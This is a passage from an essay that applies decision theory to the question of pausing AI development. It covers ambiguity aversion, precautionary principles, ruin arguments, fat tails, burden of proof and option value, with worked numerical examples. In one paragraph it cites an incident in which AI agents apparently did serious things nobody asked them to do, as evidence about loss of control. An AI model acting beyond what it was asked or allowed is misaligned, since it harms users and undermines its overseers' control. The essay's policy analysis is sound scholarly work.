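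So a person who dislikes unknown odds needs a view about r before she can conclude that we should pause, because a pause that might backfire also exposes her to plenty of unknown odds.

Climate economists have studied a version of this problem in which the cautious answer combines restraint with investment in research. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, describe a planner who distrusts her own model of the climate and the economy. She cuts emissions immediately, partly to allow time for research on clean energy, and the more she worries about uncertainty, the more she invests in that research. This resembles slowing down AI while spending more on alignment. But clean energy research doesn't heat the planet, whereas some alignment research may need the systems that a pause would prevent anyone from building.

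### Adding a permanent halt

Suppose someone proposes a permanent halt and says it is certain to be worth 60 (V = 60 in the first section's notation).

| Rule | r = 0.5 | r from 0.5 to 1.2 | Same range, with the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at midpoints | Pause | Proceed, barely | Proceed, barely |
| Maxmin | Pause | Proceed | Halt |
| α-maxmin | Pause if α is above 0.17 | Proceed | Halt if α is above 0.80, otherwise proceed |
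| Smooth, with square roots | Pause | Proceed, barely | Proceed, barely |
| Minimax regret | Pause | Pause | Proceed |

Maxmin picks the halt because 60 is higher than 50 or 38. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, trace this rule to a principle they call "Caution". Under Caution, you choose a certain option over an uncertain one unless you can show that the uncertain one is at least as good under every admissible probability. Proceeding could be worth 99, but it could also be worth 50, so it fails this test. Gilboa and colleagues admit that Caution is a demanding assumption and that many people find maxmin too extreme.

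But the halt's value is certain only because we gave it a single number while letting p and r vary. A world that never builds more advanced AI could still have a terrible pandemic, or one country could secretly break the ban. If the halt could be worth anything from 30 to 90, its worst case would be the lowest of the three options, and maxmin would favor proceeding again. Anyone who uses a worst-case rule has to examine every option's worst case equally hard, and people seldom do this for the option they already like.

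A preference for certainty can do harm even when the certainty is real. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner protecting three buildings from an earthquake. She can make two of them completely safe and leave the third to collapse, or give each a two-thirds chance of surviving. Either way, one building collapses on average. Under the first plan, exactly one will fall. Under the second, all three might fall together, and she doesn't know how likely that is. She can avoid this ambiguity only by abandoning the people in the third building.

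Adding the halt has a stranger effect under minimax regret than under maxmin. The halt is not chosen, because it could fall short of the best option by 39 points, but adding it changes the choice from pausing to proceeding. Without the halt, pausing could fall short by at most 12 points, because proceeding, the best alternative when the pause backfires, scores 50. The halt scores 60 in that case, which raises the largest shortfall for pausing to 22. The largest shortfall for proceeding stays at 21.25, because it occurs when the pause works well and is better than the halt.

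It's as if you were about to rent a flat near your office, heard about a third flat that you didn't want, and took the one by the park instead. Sometimes that makes sense, because a new option can give you information about the old ones, but here it gives no information about p or r. A government that used this rule could drop its plans for a pause because someone had proposed a permanent ban, even if it had no intention of adopting the ban. The switch also depends on a tiny difference in value. If the halt were worth 59 instead of 60, the government would go back to choosing the pause.

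### Rules that may give no verdict

All of these rules insist on an answer. Another approach is to recommend an option only when it does better under every admissible probability, and otherwise to say that the options are incomparable. Gilboa and colleagues write this as

f is at least as good as g if E_P[u(f)] ≥ E_P[u(g)] for every P in C.

The unanimity rule favors an option only if it does better under every probability in the range. It can be thought of as capturing the part of a person's preferences that she could prove to others. In the running example, the rule gives no answer even with r fixed at 0.5, because pausing does better at the high end of the range of p and proceeding does better at the low end. If the whole range of p lay above 0.095, the rule would favor pausing. But if r could be as high as 1.2, the rule would not favor pausing for any range of p.

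The economist Truman Bewley, who developed this approach, added an assumption of inertia: people keep the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability in the range. The resulting decision depends on what counts as the status quo. If it is the current pace of development, we should proceed. If it is the set of AI systems that exist today, training a more powerful one departs from it, so we should pause. Once a pause was under way, the rule would keep it going for as long as the range stayed wide. Either side can therefore use inertia to support its position by defining the status quo in its own way.

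Philosophers often prefer maximality, which permits any option unless a single available alternative beats it under every probability assignment in the set. In the running example, this permits pausing, proceeding and halting permanently. It rules out only wasteful options, such as a badly run pause that loses 10 more points than another pause without reducing the danger any further. This will disappoint someone who hoped to learn what to do, but it may accurately reflect what her evidence supports.

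DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, defends this kind of indecision, using an AI pause as an example. In the example, a reader who has gone through the arguments thinks the chance that a pause would reduce existential risk on balance is somewhere from 45 to 65 percent. If forced to guess, she would say that it reduces the risk, but DiGiovanni thinks this guess needn't be what she believes. He answers the objection that a single number would lead to better decisions by arguing that "better" usually means better according to that number, which assumes what the objector wants to prove.

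His interval is wide enough to change whether pausing is the better choice. Suppose p is 0.255, and r is 0.5 if the pause helps and 1.2 if it doesn't. Then pausing gains about 2.5 points at the 65 percent end of the interval and loses about 0.9 points at the 45 percent end.

One objection is that a range of 45 to 65 percent seems no easier to justify than one of 44 to 66. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that people adopt ranges to avoid arbitrary numbers and then face the same arbitrariness in choosing the range. She would rather describe such a person as unsure what to believe. DiGiovanni answers that writing down any vague belief takes some arbitrary rounding, but a single figure adds a judgment that the evidence doesn't support. He seems right about how to describe beliefs, but his answer helps less with a rule like maxmin, whose recommendation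 can change when the top of the range moves from 0.09 to 0.10.

Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* that, without new evidence, it can be rational to go from a range of probabilities to a precise number, but never the reverse. If they are right, a regulator who can't decide may settle on a number and act on it, but a forecaster who has put p at 5 percent can't switch to "nobody knows" just because she dislikes what 5 percent implies.

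Incomparability can also allow a series of choices that together produce a needless loss. Suppose a government is free to proceed, which is worth 100(1 − p), but orders a pause instead, as maximality allows. A month later, having learned nothing, it cancels the pause. Maximality allows this too, if we consider the second decision alone. But the disruption has reduced the value of success from 100 to 97, so the government has ended up with something worse, at every value of p, than if it had proceeded at the start.

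Kollin and colleagues avoid this with "wise choice", an idea from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. It rules out any plan whose result is worse than that of another plan the person could have carried out. The government may pause or proceed, but it shouldn't pause and then cancel for no reason. What it may choose today therefore depends partly on what it turned down earlier, which purists dislike. The rule is hard to fault as practical advice, and it suggests that anyone starting a pause should decide beforehand what sort of news would end it.

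### Setting aside what nobody can assess

If we can't tell how an action will affect most people, perhaps we should decide by its effects on the rest. Kollin and colleagues call this response to complex cluelessness "bracketing".

Their example is a choice between two charities. One saves a child from malaria, worth 10 points, and the other grants a sick child's wish, worth 1. The future is worth 50 points, or −100 if later generations run out of resources, and saving lives may affect whether they do. The chance that they run out is 30 percent if the donor grants the wish, and somewhere from 30 to 80 percent if she saves the child from malaria. The expected total is therefore 6 for the wish charity and anywhere from −60 to 15 for the malaria charity, so she can't compare them. Under bracketing, she sets aside the effects on future generations and gives to the malaria charity.

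A first version of the rule drops each person for whom the comparison is unclear and adds up the others. But two people's prospects can each be unclear while their total is clear, as when one of them is sure to gain 20 points and nobody knows which. So Kollin and colleagues favor a version that uses the largest groups whose totals can be compared. Even this version can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, because it sets aside different people in different comparisons. Kollin and colleagues use wise choice to stop anyone from losing value by trading around this cycle.

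Whether bracketing favors proceeding with AI may depend on what we bracket. If we set catastrophe aside because we're clueless about whether a pause would prevent it, we are left with the harm from delay, which favors proceeding. But a patient who would get her treatment late because of a pause could also be killed in a catastrophe. If we bracket person by person, it may be as unclear for her as for everyone else whether a pause would be better overall. We would then have to set her aside too, which could leave nobody whose interests can guide the decision.

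We could instead bracket by regions of space and time, keeping the next few years and dropping everything after them. This favors proceeding if the main near-term effects are new medicines, and pausing if they are cyberattacks and lost jobs. Clifton (2025) acknowledges in *Bracketing cluelessness* that bracketing by regions gives more guidance than bracketing by people, but that regions, unlike people, don't seem to matter morally.

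All this assumes that we are clueless about catastrophe. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who think the far future matters most, doubt that any reasonable view of AI risk is so vague that work on reducing it might be nearly worthless. Kollin and colleagues think this doubt is overconfident, because efforts to prevent disasters can backfire and nobody has thought of all the important possibilities. Their argument seems strong for effects over the next million years, but weaker for near-term questions such as whether a particular safety test will work next spring.

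### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

Many decision theorists think Ellsberg's subjects simply made an error. Howard Raiffa, who was drawn to the popular choices himself, used a coin toss to argue this. Suppose you get the bet on red if the coin lands heads and the bet on black or yellow if it lands tails. These are the two popular choices, and your chance of winning is exactly one half. Now suppose heads gets you the bet on black and tails the bet on red or yellow. These are the two unpopular choices, and your chance is again one half, whatever is in the urn. If you really preferred both of the popular bets, it's odd that a coin toss between them is no better than a coin toss between the unpopular ones.

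Ellsberg replied that Raiffa had changed the choice, since the coin removes the ambiguity that people were avoiding. That reply works for the urn, and it also shows why a coin can't help someone who follows maxmin in the AI case. Bets on black and yellow hedge each other because one wins when the other loses. But pausing and proceeding both do worst when p is 0.5, so tossing a coin between them never raises the worst case above the better of their two worst cases.

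A more serious objection is that ambiguity aversion can make people refuse free information. Suppose a regulator uses maxmin and knows that p is exactly 0.08 and that a pause would halve it. Proceeding is worth 92 and pausing 91.2, so she proceeds. Then someone offers her a free safety test that half of all models pass. She has no idea what the result means, because a dangerous model might fail the test or might be especially good at passing it.

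If all the danger lies in models that pass, a pass raises p to 0.16 and a fail lowers it to zero. If it all lies in models that fail, the reverse is true. So after either result, p could be anything from 0 to 0.16. The worst cases are now 84 for proceeding and 87.4 for pausing, so she pauses.

Before the test, she knows that it will make her pause whatever it shows, and she thinks pausing is the worse choice. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.8 points to avoid seeing the result. A regulator with a single probability for how the danger divides between passing and failing models would never give up points to avoid the result, because at worst she could ignore it.

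One defense is that the regulator's original set of beliefs was flawed. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that maxmin is consistent over time if the set of probabilities already includes every combination of the beliefs a person might hold later. Here the set must include the case in which p would be 0.16 whether the result is a pass or a fail. Her range before the test is then 0 to 0.16, and she pauses from the start. This removes the inconsistency only by discarding the one thing she knew, that p is 0.08. The method also requires her to know in advance what information will arrive and when.

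Another defense is that she should make a plan and stick to it. Before the test, she could resolve to proceed whatever the result. Kollin and colleagues are doubtful about this in general, because it asks her to act against her later preferences, and it's unclear why her earlier ranking should override her later one.

Gilboa and colleagues suggest a different standard, under which a choice is subjectively rational if nobody can convince the person making it that she is wrong. Savage's choices from the urn may well meet this standard, since he understood the argument against them better than anyone and still stood by them. A regulator who turned down a free safety test because she knew it would upset her seems less likely to meet it, since she would have to defend that reason to a legislature.

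The objection is therefore strong against maxmin as a general rule for AI policy, where ambiguous tests are common, but weaker against the idea that beliefs can be imprecise. Under maximality, the regulator has no reason to avoid the test, because even if the result makes both options permissible, she can still proceed as planned. Bracketing is more vulnerable to the objection, and Kollin and colleagues concede that their version may sometimes fail to recommend gathering information that seems clearly worth having.

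## Precaution, ruin and fat-tailed losses

Governments also have a worst-case rule, the precautionary principle, which grew out of environmental policy. People who want to slow AI down often appeal to it. Henry and Henry's *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle* (2002) traces it from the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* through a series of North Sea conferences, where the coastal states concluded in 1984 that they must not wait for proof of harm before acting. The best-known wording comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that "lack of full scientific certainty" doesn't justify delaying cost-effective action when the environment faces serious or irreversible damage.

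This is a weak version, because it rules out only one excuse for doing nothing. It doesn't specify which measures a government should take, and people can disagree widely about what counts as "cost-effective". Someone could accept it and still want to proceed with AI at full speed, on the grounds that a pause wouldn't be cost-effective.

Henry and Henry turn the weak version into a claim about decisions. A planner who considers only options to which scientists can assign definite probabilities will sometimes miss the best one. For example, a country that burns coal may refuse to switch to gas because nobody can say how much climate damage the switch would prevent. That seems right, but both sides of the AI debate can use the argument. As with Bewley's inertia assumption, what we treat as the status quo determines which option has the poorly understood benefits.

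Strong versions of the precautionary principle treat uncertainty as a reason for precaution. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe harm to the public without "scientific near-certainty" that it is safe. They reserve this rule for harms that could spread through a whole system and destroy it. Unlike the weak version, this one favors pausing, though that may change once we consider what else could destroy the system.

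### When caution costs little

Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, looks for a version that is neither empty nor extreme. He starts from maximin, the rule that compares options by their worst outcomes and ignores probabilities altogether (maxmin, by contrast, compares worst expected values). The political philosopher John Rawls thought maximin was reasonable only in special circumstances, and Gardiner adopts his conditions:

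- Nobody has reliable probabilities.
- The people choosing care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.

Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so that we don't reorganize society around every disaster somebody can imagine.

AI comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think the problem is even worse, because analysts can't yet list the harms whose probabilities they would estimate. With a new drug that might damage the liver, by contrast, doctors know what liver damage looks like and need only find out how often it happens. Carpenter and colleagues want teams to write detailed AI disaster scenarios and insurers to price them, much as the US government already makes insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary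 radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to temper both excessive pessimism and complacency. If it works, AI will move further from meeting the condition over time.

Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but whether it is realistic is more disputed. Cowen would presumably call it one distant possibility among many. The Hugging Face incident showed that AI agents can do serious things nobody asked them to do. That is some evidence for one way people could lose control of AI, though the incident was a long way from extinction. I wouldn't call a danger unrealistic just because it hasn't happened yet.

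The main difficulty is the condition that little is lost by caution. In the running example, a pause gives up 5 points out of 100, which seems small, though not to someone with a fatal disease. But unless r is zero, catastrophe, worth 0, can follow a pause as well as proceeding, so the two options have the same worst outcome and maximin doesn't favor either. A permanent halt that was certain to be worth 60 would have a better worst outcome, but it would give up as much as 40 points, which few people would call negligible. Only a pause that removed the danger completely would fit Gardiner's conditions well, since it would secure 95 points and give up 5.

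Other philosophers doubt that one rule is enough. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies to Gardiner with examples from navigation, where people use several precautionary practices that don't fit on a single scale from weak to strong. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends a principle that gives bad outcomes extra weight without considering only the worst one. It justifies the extra weight by aversion to risk, which makes sense even when the probabilities are known, rather than by aversion to unknown probabilities.

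This kind of risk aversion can change whether someone prefers to pause. Suppose a cautious person squares the probability of success before multiplying it by the value of success, so that a 90 percent chance counts as 81 percent. If a pause halves the danger, she prefers it once p exceeds about 0.05, compared with 0.095 for someone who maximizes expected value. If the pause instead raises the danger by 20 percent (r = 1.2), she prefers to proceed whatever p is.

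### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson pointed out that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an activity, it is also enough to forbid the remedy. For example, limits on fossil fuels might cause an economic collapse, which might lead to nuclear war. He compared the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the stakes are infinite. That argument runs into difficulty once we consider other gods who might punish the belief.

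The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar objection to strong precaution in general. Both regulating and not regulating can cause serious harm, so a rule against risking serious harm forbids both. He thinks the rule seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They may worry about a new medicine's side effects and forget the disease it treats.

Taleb and colleagues reply that critics like Sunstein confuse local harm with ruin. A pedestrian who crosses the road at the wrong moment dies, but the harm doesn't spread to everyone else, so Taleb's principle doesn't forbid crossing roads. This answers the complaint that nothing is totally safe, but it doesn't help much with AI, where both options might end in ruin. A pause could hand the lead to a less careful developer. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a pause, thinks an effective worldwide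 moratorium would have a 30 to 40 percent chance of producing tyranny, which could be permanent. She puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment at only 1 to 2 percent. Anyone who accepted those numbers and applied strong precaution would forbid the moratorium before they forbade AI. Her estimate for tyranny looks far too high to me for ordinary arms control, since decades of nuclear treaties haven't produced a world government, but strong precaution could forbid a moratorium even at a much lower probability.

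The philosopher of science Daniel Steel has the best reply to the objection that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), he says that anyone applying the principle must decide how much evidence of harm is enough to justify a precaution, then apply the same standard to harms the precaution itself might cause. The principle can't justify a precaution that it would also forbid. Among the precautions that pass this test, we should prefer those with smaller drawbacks.

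The result depends on the standard of evidence and on the details of the pause. If any conceivable route to catastrophe counts, neither pausing nor proceeding passes. If the standard is a plausible mechanism with some evidence behind it, a pause by one careful company while its rivals continue might fail, because falling behind is a well-understood way for a company to lose its influence over how others build AI. A pause that the leading developers adopt together, with a way to check on each other and with safety research continuing, has a better chance of passing. Supporters of a pause sometimes demand only a plausible story about AI killing everyone, but want hard evidence that a pause might backfire. Steel's test rules out both this double standard and the reverse.

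### Small chances of ruin add up

Taleb and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on how likely ruin is on any one occasion. If someone takes a small chance of total loss, survives, and takes it again, the chance of eventual loss grows. If the chance each time is q, then after n times it is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If q, the chance of ruin on each try, is one in ten thousand, the chance of ruin is about 63 percent after 10,000 tries and over 99 percent after 50,000. Repeated tries can therefore make ruin almost certain, even though each may seem reasonable alone.

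Suppose each new generation of frontier AI has a 1 percent chance of ending in catastrophe (p = 0.01). For a single generation, pausing scores 4.5 points worse than proceeding in the running example. Over ten generations, the cumulative chance of catastrophe is 9.6 percent, and if one pause would halve the danger from all ten, pausing comes out slightly ahead. A company that judged each model separately would never notice that the combined risk had passed the threshold at which pausing is better.

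But "1 percent" could mean several things, and the total depends on which one we choose.

| What the 1 percent means | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh 1 percent chance every time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| A chance that halves with each generation | 1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| A 1 percent chance that this kind of AI is deadly from the start | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Ruin is nearly certain only in the top row. In the middle row, developers learn to make AI safer quickly enough that the total risk stays small, however long they continue. In the bottom row, the 1 percent reflects our uncertainty about a single fact, and if the first generation is harmless, so are the rest. A person who says "there's a 1 percent chance that AI kills us" could mean any of these cases.

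I suspect AI falls between the top two rows, or is worse than the top one. Each generation is more capable than the last, so the chance of a catastrophe could rise even as developers learn. Taleb and colleagues are right that surviving several rounds of Russian roulette doesn't make the next round safe. Still, a pause for safety research is an attempt to move from the top row to the middle one, and whether research can do that is again a question about r.

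The ruin argument can also count against stopping. Suppose that without more advanced AI, humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of destroying itself each year. That adds up to almost 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. Taleb and colleagues treat ordinary natural risks as practically zero because life has survived them for billions of years, but humanity has no such record with nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. If advanced AI could greatly reduce these dangers, a permanent halt would leave humanity exposed to them indefinitely. The risk over a five-year pause is only about half a percent, so the argument is much stronger against a permanent halt than against a pause.

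Taleb and colleagues go further and treat ruin as infinitely bad because its harm lasts forever. On this view, any chance of ruin outweighs any finite benefit, so cost-benefit analysis is pointless. But a pause that halves the chance of ruin still leaves an infinite expected loss. Taken literally, the calculation therefore rates that pause no better than not pausing.

The natural fix is to choose whichever option has the lower chance of ruin. Pausing is then better whenever r is below 1, even if it reduces the danger by a thousandth and gives up 50 points, and proceeding is better whenever r is above 1. The choice no longer depends on p, but it depends entirely on r, and nobody knows either value.

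Taleb and colleagues warn that interventions meant to prevent ruin can introduce new systemic risks, and say that it is often wiser to remove the source of a danger than to add something to counter it. Stopping a training run removes a possible source of danger, but a long pause may require adding an international agency with the power to inspect every data center.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion without assuming that ruin is infinitely bad. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that ordinary uncertainty about how far outcomes can vary may be enough to make the expected loss unbounded, a result he called the dismal theorem.

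His model compares the present with a time about two centuries from now. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, after subtracting the damage from climate change. Let y be the natural logarithm of C, so y is zero if consumption doesn't change, and each drop of 1 in y cuts consumption by about 63 percent. A little extra consumption is worth more to people who have less. In the usual formula, its value is

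C^(−η) = e^(−ηy),

where η measures aversion to risk and is often set at about 2. The expected value of this quantity tells us, apart from discounting, how much people should give up today to provide one certain unit of consumption in the future.

Suppose first that y follows a bell curve with mean μ and a standard deviation s, and that we know both. Very bad outcomes are then so rare that the expected value is finite. It equals

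e^(−ημ + η²s²/2).

In reality, we have to estimate s from a limited number of past observations, n. We therefore average over all the values s might have, giving more weight to those that fit the data. The resulting predictions no longer follow a bell curve. They follow a Student-t distribution, whose density is proportional to

[1 + (y − μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n + k)/2),

where v is the variance in the data and k represents what we knew beforehand. Near the middle, this looks almost the same as a bell curve. Far from the middle, its probabilities shrink much more slowly, as a power of the distance. This is what economists mean by a fat tail.

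When η is 2, each further drop of 1 in y makes extra consumption about 7.4 times as valuable, so its expected value is finite only if disasters become rarer fast enough to offset this growth. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an outcome 11 units below the mean is about 36,000 times less likely than one 10 units below, which more than offsets it. On a fat tail that shrinks as the tenth power of distance, the outcome is only about 2.6 times less likely, which is too little to offset it, and the shortfall grows with every further step. The expected value of extra consumption therefore has no limit. Collecting more data makes the tail thinner, but with any finite amount of data the tail still shrinks only as a power of distance, and exponential growth eventually exceeds any power.

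Nobody can pay an infinite price, so Weitzman puts a floor under consumption, which he ties to the value of civilization's survival. The answer is then finite but depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows. Suppose a catastrophe that ends all life has a 0.5 percent chance of happening. If survival is worth 1,000 times a person's consumption, people should be willing to give up 83 percent of their consumption to avoid the catastrophe. If survival is worth 100 times their consumption, which is closer to common estimates of the value of a single life, the same formula gives 33 percent.

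Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. The harm has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, which has the absurd consequence that we'd have to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of its hitting Earth had a million zeros after the decimal point. Societies don't behave like this, and it's hard to see why they should. The tail also has to be fat enough relative to people's aversion to risk, and many fat tails aren't. Nordhaus looked at falls in output across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and found that disasters were fairly common but their tail was too thin for the theorem to apply. This is useful evidence about wars and commodity slumps but very weak evidence about AI, because none of those countries had built anything smarter than people.

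In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) shows that a thin tail may justify more action than a fat one once we limit how valuable extra consumption can become. He compares two distributions of warming that both give about a 10 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The fat-tailed one gives a 4.1 percent chance of exceeding 10°C and the thin-tailed one 0.67 percent, but the thin-tailed one makes moderate warming of 2 or 3°C more likely. If the value of extra consumption stops rising before warming reaches about 10°C, those moderate cases count for more, and the thin-tailed distribution gives the stronger case for cutting emissions.

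Weitzman anticipated part of this. He agreed that anyone can remove the infinity by adding a limit, but said that the answer then depends on the limit, which we don't understand. I think he is right, and I think his critics are also right that we can't use the theorem to decide what to do. In the running example, catastrophe is already worth 0 and nothing can be worse, so the thickness of the tail matters only through its effect on p. Pindyck sensibly points out that if there is a real chance of something close to extinction, and we can reduce that chance, we don't need a theorem about tails to justify acting.

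The same worry about tails can also lead careful people to opposite conclusions. Taleb and colleagues think genetically modified crops pose a risk of ruin, because engineers bypass the slow natural selection that makes new organisms safe. Weitzman thinks these crops are much less worrying than climate change, because nature has already tried countless genetic combinations and hardly any could take over in the wild. Both arguments rely on evolution's long record, and AI has no comparable record. Weitzman does include "runaway computer systems" in his list of other potential disasters. He feels that nothing on the list is nearly as critical as climate change, but admits that this may be little more than intuition.

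### Fat tails on both sides

The dismal theorem concerns the size of the expected loss, but a decision depends on how much each option changes that loss. Nordhaus notes that Weitzman's model doesn't contain any policies. If the worst asteroids would hit us whatever we did, they would add enormously to the expected loss without affecting the choice between policies. Similarly, if some kinds of advanced AI would be fatal however long developers prepared, those cases can't favor a pause, although they might favor a permanent halt.

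Suppose that in the running example catastrophe can be much worse than 0, perhaps because it destroys a long future that we hadn't counted. Let p be 0.01, a value at which pausing was originally the worse option.

| Value of catastrophe | Gain from pausing if it halves the danger (r = 0.5) | Gain if it backfires (r = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.5 | −5.1 |
| −1,000 | 0.5 | −7.1 |
| −10,000 | 45.5 | −25.1 |

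The worse a catastrophe would be, the stronger the case for a pause that works and against one that backfires. If a pause must do one or the other and the loss is large enough, pausing is better when it has more than about a 29 percent chance of working. That threshold may be easy to meet, but showing that a pause meets it requires evidence about pauses, and no amount of ignorance about AI can replace that evidence.

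The gains might have a fat tail too. Perhaps success would be worth 10,000 instead of 100, because AI ends disease and poverty and then does things we haven't thought of. Catastrophe would forfeit those gains as well, so they aren't the obvious reason to hurry that people sometimes take them to be. If a delay reduces the larger amount by 5 percent, the threshold for pausing stays at 9.5 percent. If it reduces it by only the original 5 points, because nearly all the gains are still there afterward, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent.

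On the other hand, when the potential gains are very large, much more is lost if a pause never ends. With p at 0.01 and r at 0.5, and with delay costing 5 points out of 10,000, the pause wins by about 45 points. If there is also a 1 percent chance that the pause becomes a permanent halt, an outcome worth 60 points, the pause loses by about 54. If both the gains and the losses are infinite, the calculation becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

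The case for precaution about AI also has to account for other disasters. Pindyck imagines twelve catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10 percent of GDP if it were the only one. We can't spend 120 percent of GDP, so we have to spend less on each than we would if we considered it alone. A government that paused AI on precautionary grounds would need to ask whether it was also taking pandemics and nuclear war seriously, and whether the pause would make them harder to deal with.

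### Who has to prove what

Many of these arguments become disputes about the burden of proof, the rule for who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question. In a 2023 essay against pausing, Belrose put the burden on those who want a moratorium, since governments don't pause most new technologies. Taleb and colleagues put it on whoever proposes the dangerous action, which here means AI developers. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen named the precautionary principle as an enemy and wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, which he called "a form of murder".

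In the running example with r = 0.5, the threshold for pausing is 9.5 percent. Developers must show that p is lower than that if they have the burden of proof, and their critics must show that it is higher if the burden is theirs. When p could be anywhere from 1 to 50 percent, neither side can meet the burden, so whoever has it loses. Deciding who has the burden is therefore almost the same as deciding whether to pause, and our ignorance about p is not enough to settle who should have it.

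Comparing the harm from wrongly pausing with the harm from wrongly proceeding can show who should bear the burden of proof. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because most people think punishing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. In the running example, wrongly proceeding could do almost five times as much harm as wrongly pausing, which is a reason to put the burden on developers. With a much lower ceiling on p, the burden should fall on those who want a pause. Anyone who assigns the burden this way has to defend a view about how bad things could plausibly get.

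Belrose's reason is a good one if AI resembles most technologies, since inventors don't usually have to prove that their inventions won't cause a catastrophe. But governments do require approval for medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and AI may belong with these instead. There is also a moral argument for putting the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, which is that people should be free to build things unless the state has a good reason to stop them. This argument carries less weight when the people who might be harmed never agreed to the risk.

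Andreessen is right that delay can kill people, and any fair comparison has to include those deaths, however many there are. The 5 points include them. Counting them removes one excuse for treating a pause as the safe default, but it doesn't make proceeding the default, since a catastrophe would kill people too. Andreessen complained in another essay that year that people who fear AI have no testable hypothesis. But his claim that delay will kill people depends on what AI systems would have discovered in the meantime, which nobody can test beforehand either.

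The standard of proof matters as much as who has to meet it. Nobody can currently show with near-certainty that a much more capable AI system would be safe, so requiring such proof amounts to a permanent halt. If a pause instead requires clear proof that a catastrophe is coming, development will in effect proceed, because the clearest proof would be the catastrophe itself. Henry and Henry think it is excessive to make people prove an activity harmless before they begin, partly because choosing not to act also has consequences.

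It may help to split the burden of proof, as lawyers do, into producing evidence and persuading the judge. Developers should produce most of the evidence, whichever side is right about the danger, because they have the models, the test results and the money, while outsiders can examine only what the companies let them see. If a regulator studies the evidence and still can't decide, the outcome depends on the law. The developer would have to wait under the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, but could go ahead under a law that only let the government block models it had found to be dangerous.

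## The value of waiting for information

Making a developer wait does more good if somebody learns something in the meantime. "Stop until we know more" is a common argument for a pause. Economists have a careful version of this argument, which they first worked out for decisions about wild land.

The idea goes back to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to an article the economist Claude Henry published the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) later gave a short version. A landowner decides in each of two periods whether to preserve or develop a tract of land. If she preserves it at first, she can still develop it later, but she can't undo development. The benefits in the second period depend on an unknown, θ, such as whether a plant that grows there can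 cure a disease. She learns θ just before the second period begins.

Write B1 for the benefit in the first period, B2 for the benefit in the second, and E for the average over what θ might be. If she develops now, she expects

B1(develop) + E[B2(develop, θ)].

If she preserves now, she can look at θ and then take whichever option is better:

B1(preserve) + E[max{B2(preserve, θ), B2(develop, θ)}].

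Suppose instead that she preserves the land but learns nothing. She then has to choose by the averages:

B1(preserve) + max{E[B2(preserve, θ)], E[B2(develop, θ)]}.

Option value is the difference between preserving with learning and preserving without it:

E[max{B2(preserve, θ), B2(develop, θ)}] − max{E[B2(preserve, θ)], E[B2(develop, θ)]}.

The option value of waiting for information can't be negative, because someone who has the information can always make the choice she would have made without it. This value also doesn't depend on risk aversion. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had replaced uncertain quantities with their averages, which leaves option value out.

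A positive option value doesn't mean the owner should wait, since by waiting she gives up whatever the land would have earned in the first period. Fisher points out that the owner gains nothing by waiting if she won't learn anything. The OECD includes the same condition in its account of cost-benefit analysis, that uncertainty and irreversibility don't make waiting valuable without an opportunity to learn.

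### What a pause would have to teach

Suppose that a pause in the running example brings no safety progress, so r = 1. The first section assumed that developers would proceed after a pause whatever they had learned. Under that assumption, such a pause could never be better than proceeding, because it gave up 5 points without reducing the danger. Now suppose instead that developers can still choose a permanent halt, worth 60, after a pause but not after proceeding, and that p is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.5.

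Proceeding immediately is worth 99 in the safe case and 50 in the dangerous one, or 74.5 on average. If developers learn p during a pause, they go ahead in the safe case, which is worth about 94 after the delay. In the dangerous case they halt, which is worth 60, because going ahead would be worth only 47.5. Pausing is then worth 77.0 on average, which is better than proceeding immediately. If they learn nothing during the pause, they go ahead anyway, and the delay leaves them with an average of 70.8 instead of 74.5.

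The option value here is 6.25 points, half of the 12.5 points that halting saves in the dangerous case. Delay loses about 3.7 points on average, so the net gain from waiting is about 2.5 points.

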